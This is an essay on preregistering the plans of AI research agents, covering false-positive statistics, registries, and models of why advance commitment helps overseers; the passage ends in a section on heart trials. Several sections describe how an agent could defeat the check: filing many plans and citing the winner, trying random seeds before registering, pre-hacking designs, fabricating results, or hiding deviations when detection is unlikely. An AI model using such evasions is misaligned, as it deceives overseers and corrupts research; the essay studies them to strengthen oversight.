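# Preregistration as an oversight tool for AI agents running autonomous research

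## What preregistration is and why it is proposed for AI research agents

Preregistration means filing a time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before anyone can see the results. Medical researchers have had a public registry for it since 2000, and many psychologists adopted it in the 2010s. In 2026 researchers began building versions of it for AI research agents, which plan, code, run and report studies with little human direction.

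A researcher who chooses an analysis after looking at the data can choose the one that gives the hoped-for answer, often without noticing, and publish only that analysis. Readers of the finished paper cannot see that this happened. Preregistration lets them compare the paper with a plan filed before the researcher saw the data.

Registrations vary widely in detail. Some include a pre-analysis plan, which specifies which analyses the researcher will run, with which variables, exclusions and models. A plan may include if-then rules. In *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*, the Center for Open Science recommends arranging these in a decision tree, so that a researcher can commit to one test if the data follow a bell curve and to another if they don't. The Center is the non-profit that runs the Open Science Framework, the best-known general registry.

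A registered report adds peer review before the study begins. The researchers send a journal their introduction, methods and analysis plan. Once reviewers are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers carry out the plan. Reviewers then check the final paper against the plan. Registered reports also do much more than plain preregistration to address publication bias, the habit of leaving disappointing results unpublished. *Preregistration and Registered Reports* (Thompson, 2024), a training course at Oxford, traces the idea to the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in 1976 and its modern form to the journal *Cortex* in 2012. By 2024, more than 300 journals offered registered reports.

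### What an entry contains, and what its time stamp proves

AsPredicted, a registry that three behavioural scientists launched in December 2015, uses an eight-question form, reprinted in Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018). The researcher states whether any data exist yet, what the hypothesis is, how the study will measure its main outcome, what conditions participants will face, exactly which analyses will test the hypothesis, what the rule is for excluding observations, and how many observations the study will collect. The eighth question leaves space for anything else. The site turns the answers into a time-stamped, one-page PDF with a link for checking that the file is genuine.

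Short answers can leave many details unspecified. Thompson has students analyze the sentence "We expect to collect data from 100 subjects." It is unclear whether the 100 includes people who are later excluded, and whether the researchers would analyze the extra ten if 110 people turn up.

*Preregistration of Research Plans*, from the Association for Psychological Science, defines a plan as "preregistered" when it has been date-stamped and locked in an online repository. The stamp proves that the text existed on a given date, but not that the data came later or that the researcher had not already looked at them. This limitation matters a good deal for existing datasets. The Center for Open Science distinguishes data that do not exist yet, data that nobody has observed, data that others have seen but the researcher has not, and data that the researcher holds but has not analysed for the question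 at hand. The researcher has to certify which description applies, and the time stamp does not help confirm it.

Two AI papers acknowledge, unusually, that their evidence of preregistration is limited. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in an AI model's persona over long coding sessions, includes cryptographic hashes of its 15 planning documents. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any edit to the file changes it. The paper states that the hashes show only that the documents are intact, and that the evidence that they preceded the data is the dates typed at the top. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) relies on the dated history of its own code repository, which it describes as weaker than an external registration. That seems right, since the owner of a repository can rewrite its history.

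Researchers may still depart from a registered plan. The Center for Open Science expects most studies to change somewhat and asks researchers to keep a running document of the changes. It also asks them to report every planned analysis and label the unplanned ones. The labels distinguish confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, from exploratory analysis, which looks for hypotheses in the data. Both are legitimate, but data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also provide an independent test of it.

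### From drug trials to psychology and economics

Registration began in medicine. According to *History, Policies, and Laws*, the official account on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, Congress first required a public register of certain drug trials in 1997, and the site opened in February 2000. Its intended readers included seriously ill people and researchers. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication, which gave researchers a strong reason to comply. The next year, the World Health Organization set a minimum of 20 items for each entry. A 2007 law widened the US requirements, added results reporting, and set fines of up to $10,000 a day. Since 2008 the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, has required registration before a trial recruits its first subject.

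Psychology adopted preregistration later, after embarrassments in its own research. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) date the change to 2010–2012, when a series of events led psychologists to examine their methods. In one, social psychology's most prestigious journal published nine experiments in which Daryl Bem, using generally accepted research practices, seemed to show extrasensory perception. A major fraud case came to light in the same period. The replication crisis followed, as researchers repeated published studies and often failed to find the published effects.

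Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn first proposed disclosure as the remedy, in 2011. Authors would list every variable, condition and exclusion, and set a rule in advance for ending data collection, but they would not file a plan. By 2018 the three were advocating preregistration, arguing that it lets a sceptic verify what is disclosed. Registrations on the Open Science Framework grew from 38 in 2012 to 36,675 by the end of 2019, according to Bakker in *Improving the Quality and Specificity of Preregistration*.

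Since at least the early 1980s, economists have worried about specification search, which means trying several versions of an analysis and choosing among them after seeing the results. The American Economic Association now runs a registry for randomised trials. Machine learning has had only scattered experiments with preregistration. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) mentions two: a 2020 NeurIPS workshop that reviewed protocols before results existed, and a 2023 template by Hofman and colleagues that fixes data, metrics and baselines before the researcher uses the test set.

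### False positives and analytic flexibility

If a researcher gives one group a drug that does nothing and another a sugar pill, the two groups will still differ a little by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. So when there is no effect, a single test will still produce a statistically significant result, called a false positive, about one time in twenty.

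More tests mean more chances. One test of a non-existent effect avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, and k independent tests all avoid it with probability 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95^k

which comes to 23% for 5 tests and 64% for 20. A researcher can compensate with a multiplicity correction, a stricter threshold that allows for the number of tests. The simplest version divides 0.05 by k, so 20 tests would each have to reach 0.0025, and the overall risk falls back to just under 5%. But the correction needs the true k. A reader who sees one test out of twenty will use k = 1.

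When researchers run many tests and publish only one, the extra tests usually come from analytic flexibility, the range of defensible choices that a study leaves open, and rarely from separate experiments. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reviewed about 30 articles to see which reaction times psychologists discard as too fast, and found cut-offs at 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, at the fastest 2.5%, and at two standard deviations below the mean. All of these are defensible, but a researcher who tries several until one yields p < 0.05, and does not report the others, is p-hacking.

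To measure how often false positives would occur, they simulated experiments with no real effect, 15,000 for each situation, starting from two groups of 20 observations. They then counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
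| Whether and how to control for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The false-positive rate from choosing among two outcomes and their average is lower than the 14% that three independent tests would give, because the three measures are correlated. Even so, four ordinary choices combined raise the false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to about 61%. That figure applies to a researcher who exploits all four choices and stops at the first statistically significant result. It is not an estimate of how many published findings are false, which also depends on how often researchers behave this way and how many of their hypotheses are true.

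Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated this with real people. They reported that, among 20 students, those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard an instrumental track (p = 0.040). Every statement in the write-up was true, but it omitted that there had been 34 students and a third song, that the students had answered a dozen questions, and that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It also didn't mention that the effect depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

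### When only one analysis is run

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this can apply even to a study with a single analysis. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about exclusions, variables and comparisons. In a preregistered test, the researcher fixes φ before seeing y. In a fishing expedition, the researcher computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. They think an intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), is the most common. In this case, the researcher runs one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

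For example, a researcher might expect a treatment to work without having decided on whom. The averages show a bigger gap among the men, and the researcher thinks of a sensible reason for it and tests only the men. Had the gap been bigger among the women, the researcher would have tested them instead. With two equal groups and no real effect, this single test is significant whenever either group's test would have been, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, rather than 5%.

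Gelman and Loken's own examples come from published psychology. One study reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers replied to criticism that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted that hypothesis, and so would several definitions of the fertile days. A p-value describes how often a procedure would give such a result across all the datasets that chance might have produced, and for many of those datasets the researchers would reasonably have chosen a different analysis.

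One answer to this is that a paper should report what its authors found, whatever they expected. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this view, but point out that the p-value then loses its meaning and the finding becomes exploratory. They add that multiplicity matters much less when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

The American Statistical Association said in 2016 that readers need to know how many analyses a researcher conducted, and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but said they also need to know which analyses the researcher would have run on different data. An overseer who wants both kinds of information can ask for a complete log of the analyses an agent ran and a plan, written before the results, that is specific enough to show what it would have run on different data.

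### Where a research agent makes its choices

Thompson's slides include the remark that there would be "No practical need" for preregistration "if we were all robots". The robots turn out to face the same choices. Given a question such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state, and a large international survey, a research agent goes through a loop:

1. It turns the question into something measurable, and so chooses a measure of immigration and a measure of support.
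2. It writes code, and chooses which countries and respondents to include, what to control for and which model to fit.
3. It runs the code and gets an estimate.
4. It inspects the estimate and decides whether this is an answer, a bug or a sign that the model is wrong.
5. It revises the code and runs it again, or stops. From here on every choice can depend on results.
6. It writes the report, and chooses which of its results go in.

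Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, describes a stripped-down version as an algorithm. The agent proposes a script, and a fixed program scores it. The loop keeps the script if the score improves and otherwise returns to the best one so far, and a log records every attempt. Three searches for a better way to combine forecasts of euro-area growth ran 661 experiments in total. The agent could not change the data or the scoring rule, and Shin compares this restriction to a pre-analysis plan.

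The multiple-testing arithmetic is the same whether a person or an agent runs the tests, and Gelman and Loken's argument covers any procedure in which analysis choices depend on the data. Agents may not share the human motives for p-hacking, and whether they search for and select favourable results has to be tested by experiment. Agents do make repeated analysis cheaper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent's analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so twenty would cost about $34. The chance of at least one false positive among those twenty is lower than the 64% for independent tests, because analyses of one dataset overlap, but a reader who sees only the chosen report can't work out how much lower.

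Agents already do a fair amount of research. Campbell (2026) reported on 17 September that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work. This is Anthropic's own estimate, based on ratings by its own models, and people supervise the work. Agents are less widely used outside the AI companies. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of the 1,260 social scientists who answered a survey in February and March 2026 had adopted coding agents. The AI Scientist, a highly autonomous system, goes from idea through experiments to manuscript. Its developers submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one passed peer review (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026).

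Checking has not kept pace. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) and found released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

Some proposed remedies borrow directly from preregistration. *CONFIRM* (2026), a system for brain-imaging studies, locks and hashes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outcome data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that conferences, journals and funders should make registration standard for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects. That problem is related to preregistering research run by agents, and many of the same choices are still open.

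A plan helps only if somebody can check the work against it, and the finished paper may not be enough for that. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an automated checker looking for results picked after the fact was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than chance, and 70% of the time when also given the logs and code. Two questions follow from this, whether research agents should have to commit to a plan before they see results and whether a reviewer could tell if an agent had not kept to its plan.

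## Theory: what committing to a plan can and cannot guarantee

A 5% significance test keeps its 5% false-positive rate only if the researcher would have run the same analysis on any data that chance might have produced. A plan can secure this, whether a person or an agent writes it, when three things hold:

1. The plan leaves open one analysis, or a known number of them.
2. An outsider can confirm the date on which the author fixed it.
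3. On that date the author had not seen the results that bear on it.

If the plan is vague, its author can look at the data and then choose among the analyses the plan allows. If the plan has no provable date, the author can write it after running the analysis. Even a precise, correctly dated plan offers no protection if the author chose the analysis because it had already worked.

### Leaving one analysis, or a known number

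*Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz, 2026) uses a standard of completeness that Wicherts and colleagues proposed in 2016. An ideal plan describes every step from hypothesis to final report, leaves only one way to interpret each step, and rules out any further steps. Authors easily forget the last requirement, but without it a plan can describe one regression perfectly and still leave its author free to run a second one on women only.

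A preregistered analysis can depend on the data, as long as the plan specifies how. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019), which gives a framework for clinical trials, requires a deterministic rule for any such choice, so that the same data always lead to the same analysis. *In Praise of Moderation* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of researchers registering an algorithm that will select their control variables, instead of listing the variables in advance.

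A deterministic rule does not by itself hold the error rate at 5%. Testing whichever sex shows the larger gap has a 9.75% false-positive rate whether the researcher improvises the choice or registers it as a rule. Registering the rule lets a reader see it, work out the rate and insist on a threshold of about 0.025. A reader can also correct for a plan that permits a fixed number of analyses. Two outcomes, two exclusion rules and two models allow eight analyses, so the reader can divide the 0.05 threshold by eight.

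Proponents of preregistration disagree about incomplete plans. Hardwicke and Wagenmakers, whose 2023 argument Maziarz summarises, think a plan that fixes some of the choices brings some of the benefit, while Lakens and colleagues require a plan that fixes all of them. The arithmetic partly supports Hardwicke and Wagenmakers. If the tests are independent, reducing the number of analyses left open from eight to two lowers the false-positive rate from 34% to about 10%. But a reader who can't tell whether the plan left two or eight analyses open can't correct for them.

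People also make choices without noticing, and they can't register those in advance. Van Drimmelen and colleagues (2024), again according to Maziarz, watched medical researchers carry out a registered trial in the Netherlands and saw them make some decisions without considering any alternative. An agent has an advantage because it can write the whole analysis script in advance, test it on simulated data and file it as the plan. The script won't run until the agent has decided which rows to drop. Some scripts will still fail on real data, and each repair will involve a new choice.

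### Proving the date, and counting the plans

An outside registry can establish when a plan existed, but readers cannot tell from one entry how many other plans were filed. An agent could file twenty plans for one dataset, each with a different analysis, and later cite the one that succeeded. Every time stamp would be genuine, but the risk of a false positive would be as high as if the agent had openly run twenty tests.

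An agent can easily write twenty credible plans for one study, which few people would bother to do. An overseer therefore needs to see every plan the agent filed for that dataset, including those it abandoned. This is easier to arrange if the operator controls the registry account.

### Registering after the results are known

The most direct way to defeat preregistration is to run a study privately, register the plan after the study has worked, and present the old data as new. Suppose a laboratory tests twenty useless treatments, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one will look effective. The laboratory registers a plan to test that one, waits a few weeks and publishes the data it already had. A reviewer who compares the plan with the paper will find nothing wrong, because the plan is complete, its date is genuine and the paper follows it exactly. If the laboratory had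 instead repeated the study on new participants after registering, the private run would have done no harm, because a false positive has only a 5% chance of recurring.

In a computational experiment, an agent can preregister a result it has already seen with almost no effort. Many such experiments depend on a random seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices in a run. An agent can try twenty seeds, register a plan that names the successful one, and then follow that plan exactly to get the same result again. Someone else can prevent this by drawing the seeds after the agent has registered its plan.

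A plan is harder to keep independent of the data when the dataset already exists, because a research agent often has the file in its workspace from the start. A human researcher who certifies not having looked at the data is at least reporting from memory. An agent in a fresh session may truthfully state that it has not looked, even though an earlier session of the same system did and left notes behind. The agent may also have learned about the results in training. If the dataset is a much-studied public survey, a language model has probably read papers that report which variables are correlated, so its plan is not blind even if it never opens the file.

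*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) argues for testing predictions on new observations and discusses what to do when the data already exist. The closest substitute for new data is holdout data, which a custodian keeps from the analyst until the plan is final. The agent explores the rest of the data freely and commits to a plan, which the custodian then runs on the holdout. Splitting the data reduces precision. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect in the full dataset has only about a 51% chance in a random half of it. A holdout also works properly only once. If the agent submits twenty hypotheses in turn and learns the outcome each time, it is searching the holdout as it would any other data.

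A custodian can also keep the whole dataset locked until the plan arrives, and log every access. This guards against early peeking but not against what the model learned in training. Using data that nobody has collected yet avoids both problems. Such data could come from the next wave of a survey, a new experiment or, for tests of AI models, an unreleased model. Waiting for it usually delays the research.

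### Why a reader needs the plan in advance

Traditional statistical theory assumes that one person collects the data and draws the conclusions, and that person would gain nothing from a public commitment. In *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, Kasy and Spiess (2024) explain why commitment can be useful by modeling research as a game between two parties. An analyst sends a message, then sees the data, then reports some of the results. A decision-maker, such as a drug regulator or a journal editor, reads the message and the report and decides yes or no. The analyst always wants a yes. The analyst may omit results but may not falsify them, and the decision-maker cannot tell an omitted result from one that never existed.

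In their opening example, two experiments estimate the same effect. The decision-maker believes the first produced usable data with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5, and wants to test at the 5% level whether the effect is positive. The table shows the consequences of four ways of testing.

| How the decision-maker tests | False-positive rate if both experiments produced data | Chance of detecting a very large effect |
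|---|---|---|
| Accepts whatever the analyst reports | about 11% | 95% |
| Demands both results | 5% | 45% |
| Uses only the first experiment | 5% | 90% |
| Asks beforehand which experiments have data, then demands all of those | 5% | 95% |

The 11% arises because the analyst can report the first result, the second or the two combined, whichever looks best. A reader who demands both results prevents this, but also discards every case in which one experiment really did fail. Only the advance message avoids both problems. Kasy and Spiess find larger differences with ten experiments. The trusting reader then declares a nonexistent effect nearly half the time, while the reader who demands all ten results detects a real effect less than 5% of the time.

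They also prove that, for hypothesis tests, the best arrangement looks much like a pre-analysis plan. The analyst picks any valid test of the full data in advance, and the decision-maker applies it, assuming the worst about every result the analyst fails to report. An overseer could apply this rule to agents unchanged. If the plan lists ten outcomes and the report has nine, the overseer gives the missing one the value most damaging to the claim.

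In this model, a plan is useful only if the two parties want different things and the analyst knows something the decision-maker doesn't. If they shared the same goals, the analyst could just as well send the message after seeing the data. The model understates the case for plans because its analysts never fool themselves. A plan also helps sincere researchers who can fool themselves, like those Gelman and Loken describe.

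Whether an agent's goals conflict with its overseer's depends on its training and instructions, which the overseer often can't check. The problem Kasy and Spiess study also depends on private knowledge, and agents might differ most from people in this respect. Kasy and Spiess note that the problem becomes trivial if the decision-maker knows which results exist, since the decision-maker can then demand them all. A complete log of an agent's runs would come close to providing that knowledge. Machines have kept such records before. Ding and colleagues describe a "Robot Scientist" that studied yeast genetics two decades ago, part of a line of systems that logged hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. Most newer systems do not publish such records, but an overseer inside the organisation that runs the agent could require them.

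Even a complete log would not replace the plan, because it omits the analyses the agent would have run if the data had been different and doesn't show which results the agent had good reason to expect. In Kasy and Spiess's model, a decision-maker who gets no advance message cannot use the analyst's expertise, because an analyst who has seen the results can claim to have expected the favourable ones.

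### How much detail is worth having

Banerjee and colleagues, who were early users of detailed plans, object to long ones and think the short form on the American Economic Association's registry is often enough. The World Bank blog Development Impact remarked that researchers were bound to pay attention, because the group included editors of several leading economics journals. By January 2020 the registry held 3,165 trials, 1,153 of them registered before the intervention began. About a third of trials also had a separate analysis plan, and a random sample of 25 of these plans ranged from one to thirty pages.

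Critics of detailed pre-analysis plans worry most about the effort of working through every contingency. Field experiments often have a short window in which to start, and writing the plan leaves researchers less time to test the questionnaire. A detailed plan can also stop fitting if a partner changes the programme, half the participants drop out or a better statistical method appears. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) mentions an experiment whose follow-up work took ten additional plans totalling 368 pages. If journals also discount everything outside the plan, researchers may avoid complicated experiments or ignore what they learn along the way.

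Banerjee and colleagues treat the plan as a record of first intentions, which researchers may depart from openly. In one of their examples, researchers study whether an after-school programme reduces arrests. Their registered plan controls for race, income and gender, but they later realise that policing also varies by neighbourhood. When they control for location, the programme appears to work; without that control, the estimate is noisy or close to zero. The researchers should show both analyses and label them. Banerjee and colleagues suggest covering everything else in the plan in a separate short report, the "populated" plan, which gives each planned result or explains why it is missing.

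*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* formalizes the reason for departing from a plan. A researcher registers the specification with the lowest expected error given what is known at the time. Once the researcher has seen the data, a different specification may have a lower expected error, and a sensible researcher reports both. A departure is therefore not in itself a sign of p-hacking, but the ordinary p-value no longer applies to the new specification because the same data were used to choose it and to produce its result.

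The argument that detailed plans take too much work to write mostly doesn't apply to agents, which can draft contingencies for as long as their operators pay for computation. But people still have to read the plans, and Banerjee and colleagues warn that a long plan with many amendments buries readers in detail. It might be better to split the plan into one page for people, with the question, main outcome and test, and a script that a program can compare with what the agent ran. Keeping the plan simple may only slightly reduce the chance of detecting an effect. In an example that Kasy and Spiess calibrate to forecasts by 208 experts, the best possible plan detects an effect 52% of the time, and a plan with a standard textbook test does so 50% of the time. The gap widens to 32% against 26% when the author doesn't know which data will be available.

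Banerjee and colleagues make an exception for studies in which someone has a stake in the result, and they want more detail in those cases. The exception would apply when a company's agent evaluates the company's own product.

### When hiding a deviation pays

A plan restrains only those who expect to suffer for breaking it. Let G be the gain from an undisclosed deviation, p the probability that someone detects it and L the penalty. If the offender keeps the gain either way, hiding the deviation pays when

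G > p × L

At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed ten times the gain to deter an agent from deviating from its plan. If detection also cancels the gain, deviating is worthwhile when (1 − p) × G > p × L, where p is the chance of detection, G is the gain and L is the penalty, so the penalty only has to exceed nine times the gain. At a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed twice the gain in the first case, or the gain itself in the second.

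The right-hand side should also include c, the work or money needed to search for a favourable analysis. For a person, c might be several weeks of work, which alone discourages a lot of searching. For Miao and colleagues' agent, it was about $1.68. The penalty also changes, because an agent has no career to lose by cheating, as a human researcher does, and a threat can influence it only through its training or instructions. The penalty therefore has to fall on the operator, who can lose money or reputation, and who must then have some way to control what the agent does.

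If an overseer's only response to detecting an undisclosed deviation is to discard the result, L is zero, and deviating is worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × G exceeds the cost of a retry. With a gain worth $1,000 and a 90% chance of detection, the expected gain is $100, while a retry costs $1.68. Discarding bad results is a weak deterrent against an agent unless detection is almost certain.

Almost certain detection is more realistic for agents than for people. If a separate program logs every command, it can compare the log with the plan each time with little effort, and an overseer can rerun the agent on the same task to see what it does. Repeated deviations also raise the chance of exposure. If each deviation has an independent 10% chance of being exposed, an agent that deviates in twenty studies has only a 12% chance of escaping every time. One exposure could then cast doubt on all of that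 system's work, since other copies of the same model presumably behave alike. All of this depends on the agent being unable to edit the log.

### Does preregistration improve inference at all?

Some critics would consider much of this beside the point. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) separate a strong claim, that preregistration solves statistical problems such as the accumulation of false positives, from a weak one, that it prompts researchers to think harder. Against the strong claim, they argue that we can learn about a theory from a test only to the extent that the test's statistical model represents the theory. Preregistration doesn't change that representation, so when theory and model are only loosely connected, better statistics do little for the theory. On the weak claim, they see little reason why registering a study should lead anyone to a better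 theory.

The paper's premises seem right, but they support a narrower conclusion than its original title, "Preregistration is redundant, at best". An agent that measures support for the welfare state with a bad survey question will learn little about it, however carefully it registers, but that doesn't justify also accepting a 61% false-positive rate. Wagenmakers takes roughly this view in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, where he agrees with almost all of the paper's main arguments but not with its title. He writes that in a perfect world, theory would be strong enough to dictate the analysis, or "Bayesian robots" would update their beliefs on fully reported data, but in the real world even astrophysicists keep a barrier between the analyst and the data. Today's research agents differ from those robots because they have a great deal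 of freedom in choosing analyses and their reports may be incomplete.

Devezer and colleagues (2021) object to the idea that researchers may use data only once, and they have a point. In a sequential trial, researchers analyse the accumulating data several times, using stricter thresholds to keep the overall error rate at 5%. Readers need to know how often the researchers looked at the data and what they would have done each time, and a plan is a convenient place to find this.

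*Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretability and Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020) objects that readers can judge a finding without knowing when anyone thought of it, provided they have a clear rationale for the hypothesis and analysis, open data and materials, and evidence that the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. Rubin calls this "contemporary transparency". He prefers it to the "historical transparency" that preregistration offers, which tells readers what certain researchers predicted at a certain time. Elsewhere he adds that historical transparency is narrow, because it directs attention to the researchers' predictions and away from other ways of reading the data.

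Contemporary transparency suits agents in one respect, since they can easily run alternative analyses. But an agent that has seen the results can select twenty alternatives that agree with its preferred analysis and give a fluent reason for each. A robustness check is much more convincing if someone else chooses the alternatives, or if the agent chooses them before seeing results, and the second option is a form of preregistration.

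Lakens answers Rubin's kind of argument with the severe test, a concept he takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A claim has passed a severe test if the procedure would very probably have exposed the claim had it been false. Two reports could present the same data, the same analysis and p = 0.03 but come from different procedures. One reports a single planned test, which would have exposed a false claim 95% of the time. The other reports the best of twenty independent tests, which would have done so only 36% of the time. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how many tests were run and whether the reported one was planned. Maziarz cites Lakens for the view that preregistration lets others assess a test's capacity to falsify a prediction.

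Rubin (2024) replies that registering a prediction adds nothing on Karl Popper's account of severe tests. Popper tied severity to how improbable the predicted result would be without the theory, and that improbability does not depend on when someone wrote the prediction down. On Mayo's account the prediction's history does matter. But Rubin argues that if researchers may depart from the plan when the data seem to call for it, their real procedure is "follow the plan unless something comes up", and nobody knows its error rate.

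The reply about deviations is strong for human research, because deviations are common there, and it is also a useful guide for agents. An operator can run the registered script unchanged, label that result confirmatory, and report anything the agent does afterwards as exploratory. If the script crashes, there is no confirmatory result. Few human teams would accept that after two years of fieldwork, but it is a small setback for an agent that can draw fresh data overnight.

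### Should agents try to refute their own claims instead?

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose a different discipline, in which agents spend their effort looking for ways a claim could fail. They argue that data-analysis agents need this because they lack the correction software agents get when bad code fails tests and has to be fixed. Rerunning a regression with other controls adds another plausible story but no new facts about the world.

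In one demonstration of the danger, two agents analyzed the same US health survey, from 2017–2018. Agent A was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B was told to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods. Agent A reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). Agent B reported essentially no association (p = 0.855).

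The two results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. Agent B's estimate is per single unit. Converted to Agent A's scale, the confidence interval from B's less precise analysis runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes A's estimate. A casual reader would still draw opposite conclusions from the two results, and each agent delivered what it had been told to deliver. Olken's *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* (2015) cites a demonstration by Casey, Glennerster and Miguel that human researchers with opposite agendas could also assemble two coherent, contradictory sets of findings from one field experiment.

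Under Fa and Culjak's standard, an agent would report its best attempts to refute each claim it bases on existing data, for instance by testing for confounding, selection or measurement error. Journals would require a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to test it. Fa and Culjak would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. Scientists have always known they should try to refute their own claims, but they preferred to spend the time on their next paper. An agent can produce an analysis with very little effort and can try to refute it just as easily, so omitting the attempt is harder to excuse.

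Attempts to refute a claim need a plan too, because they also involve choices. An agent that wants its claim to survive can choose weak checks, or run many and report only those the claim passed. An overzealous critic who runs enough checks will probably find one that a true claim fails by chance. Somebody has to decide beforehand which checks count and what outcome would refute the claim.

POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues (2025) that Fa and Culjak cite as proof that the approach is feasible, combines the two ideas. Its agents design falsification tests one after another, and the system converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect. The system can multiply the e-values from successive tests, and if there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The agent can therefore stop or continue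 after any test, without fixing the number of tests in advance. But the guarantee requires each test to be valid given the results of earlier ones, so the agent must still specify each test before seeing its result, in effect registering one test at a time.

Huang and colleagues report that POPPER validated hypotheses as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. But it works only on existing databases. Fa and Culjak describe a case where it accepted a genetic association in one type of blood cell as evidence of regulation where none exists. They want agents to design new experiments that could separate rival explanations. Predictions about new experiments are also the easiest to register, because nobody has seen the data.

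### What a perfect plan still lets through

A plan fixes how conclusions are drawn from the data, but it doesn't ensure that the question is worth asking or that the design is good. Suppose an agent compares two groups of 10 when the true difference is half a standard deviation. The test will detect the difference less than 20% of the time, so the agent will probably report that it found no difference, even if it follows its plan exactly. An agent or operator that wants a reassuring answer, such as that a new model is no more dangerous than the last, can get it openly by registering a sample that is too small.

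Preregistration also cannot rule out fabrication. Kasy and Spiess exclude it by assuming that the analyst can hide results but not alter them. An agent that invents its numbers can make them match any plan exactly. To catch this, an overseer has to look at the raw outputs, preferably in a log that the agent could not write to.

A researcher can also choose a plan to produce a given answer, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". Journals reward novelty, and empirical results often depend on small choices of design and analysis. A team that knows the literature can guess which choices will contradict the accepted finding and register those. If many teams do this, carefully registered studies will disagree with one another. Maziarz also cites evidence of "null-hacking" in registered economics experiments, in which researchers appear to have selected results that support a conclusion of no effect.

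An agent is well placed to pre-hack because it may have absorbed much of the literature and can simulate a hundred designs before it files one. Agent A in the vitamin D experiment could have predicted from earlier papers which adjustments tend to preserve the association, and registered those without opening the survey. To prevent this, someone without a stake in the answer would have to choose the plan or challenge it before the study starts, as reviewers do for a registered report. Kasy and Spiess mention adversarial review as a possible complement to plans, or even a substitute for them, but do not model it.

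## Comparisons of registered and unregistered studies

If preregistration stops researchers from searching for favourable analyses, registered studies should report fewer positive results than similar unregistered ones. A positive result is one that supports the study's hypothesis, usually by reaching statistical significance. Researchers have made this comparison in medicine, psychology, economics, sports science and parapsychology, and found gaps ranging from zero to more than 50 percentage points. None of them could randomly assign studies to register, so every gap has more than one possible explanation.

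### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined the large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. All 25 later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

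Tougher competitors don't explain the difference well, because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo for comparison. Publication bias can't explain much either, because the Institute's trials of this size nearly always get published. The most suggestive evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that they had not declared as primary. If the investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success, almost exactly the rate before 2000.

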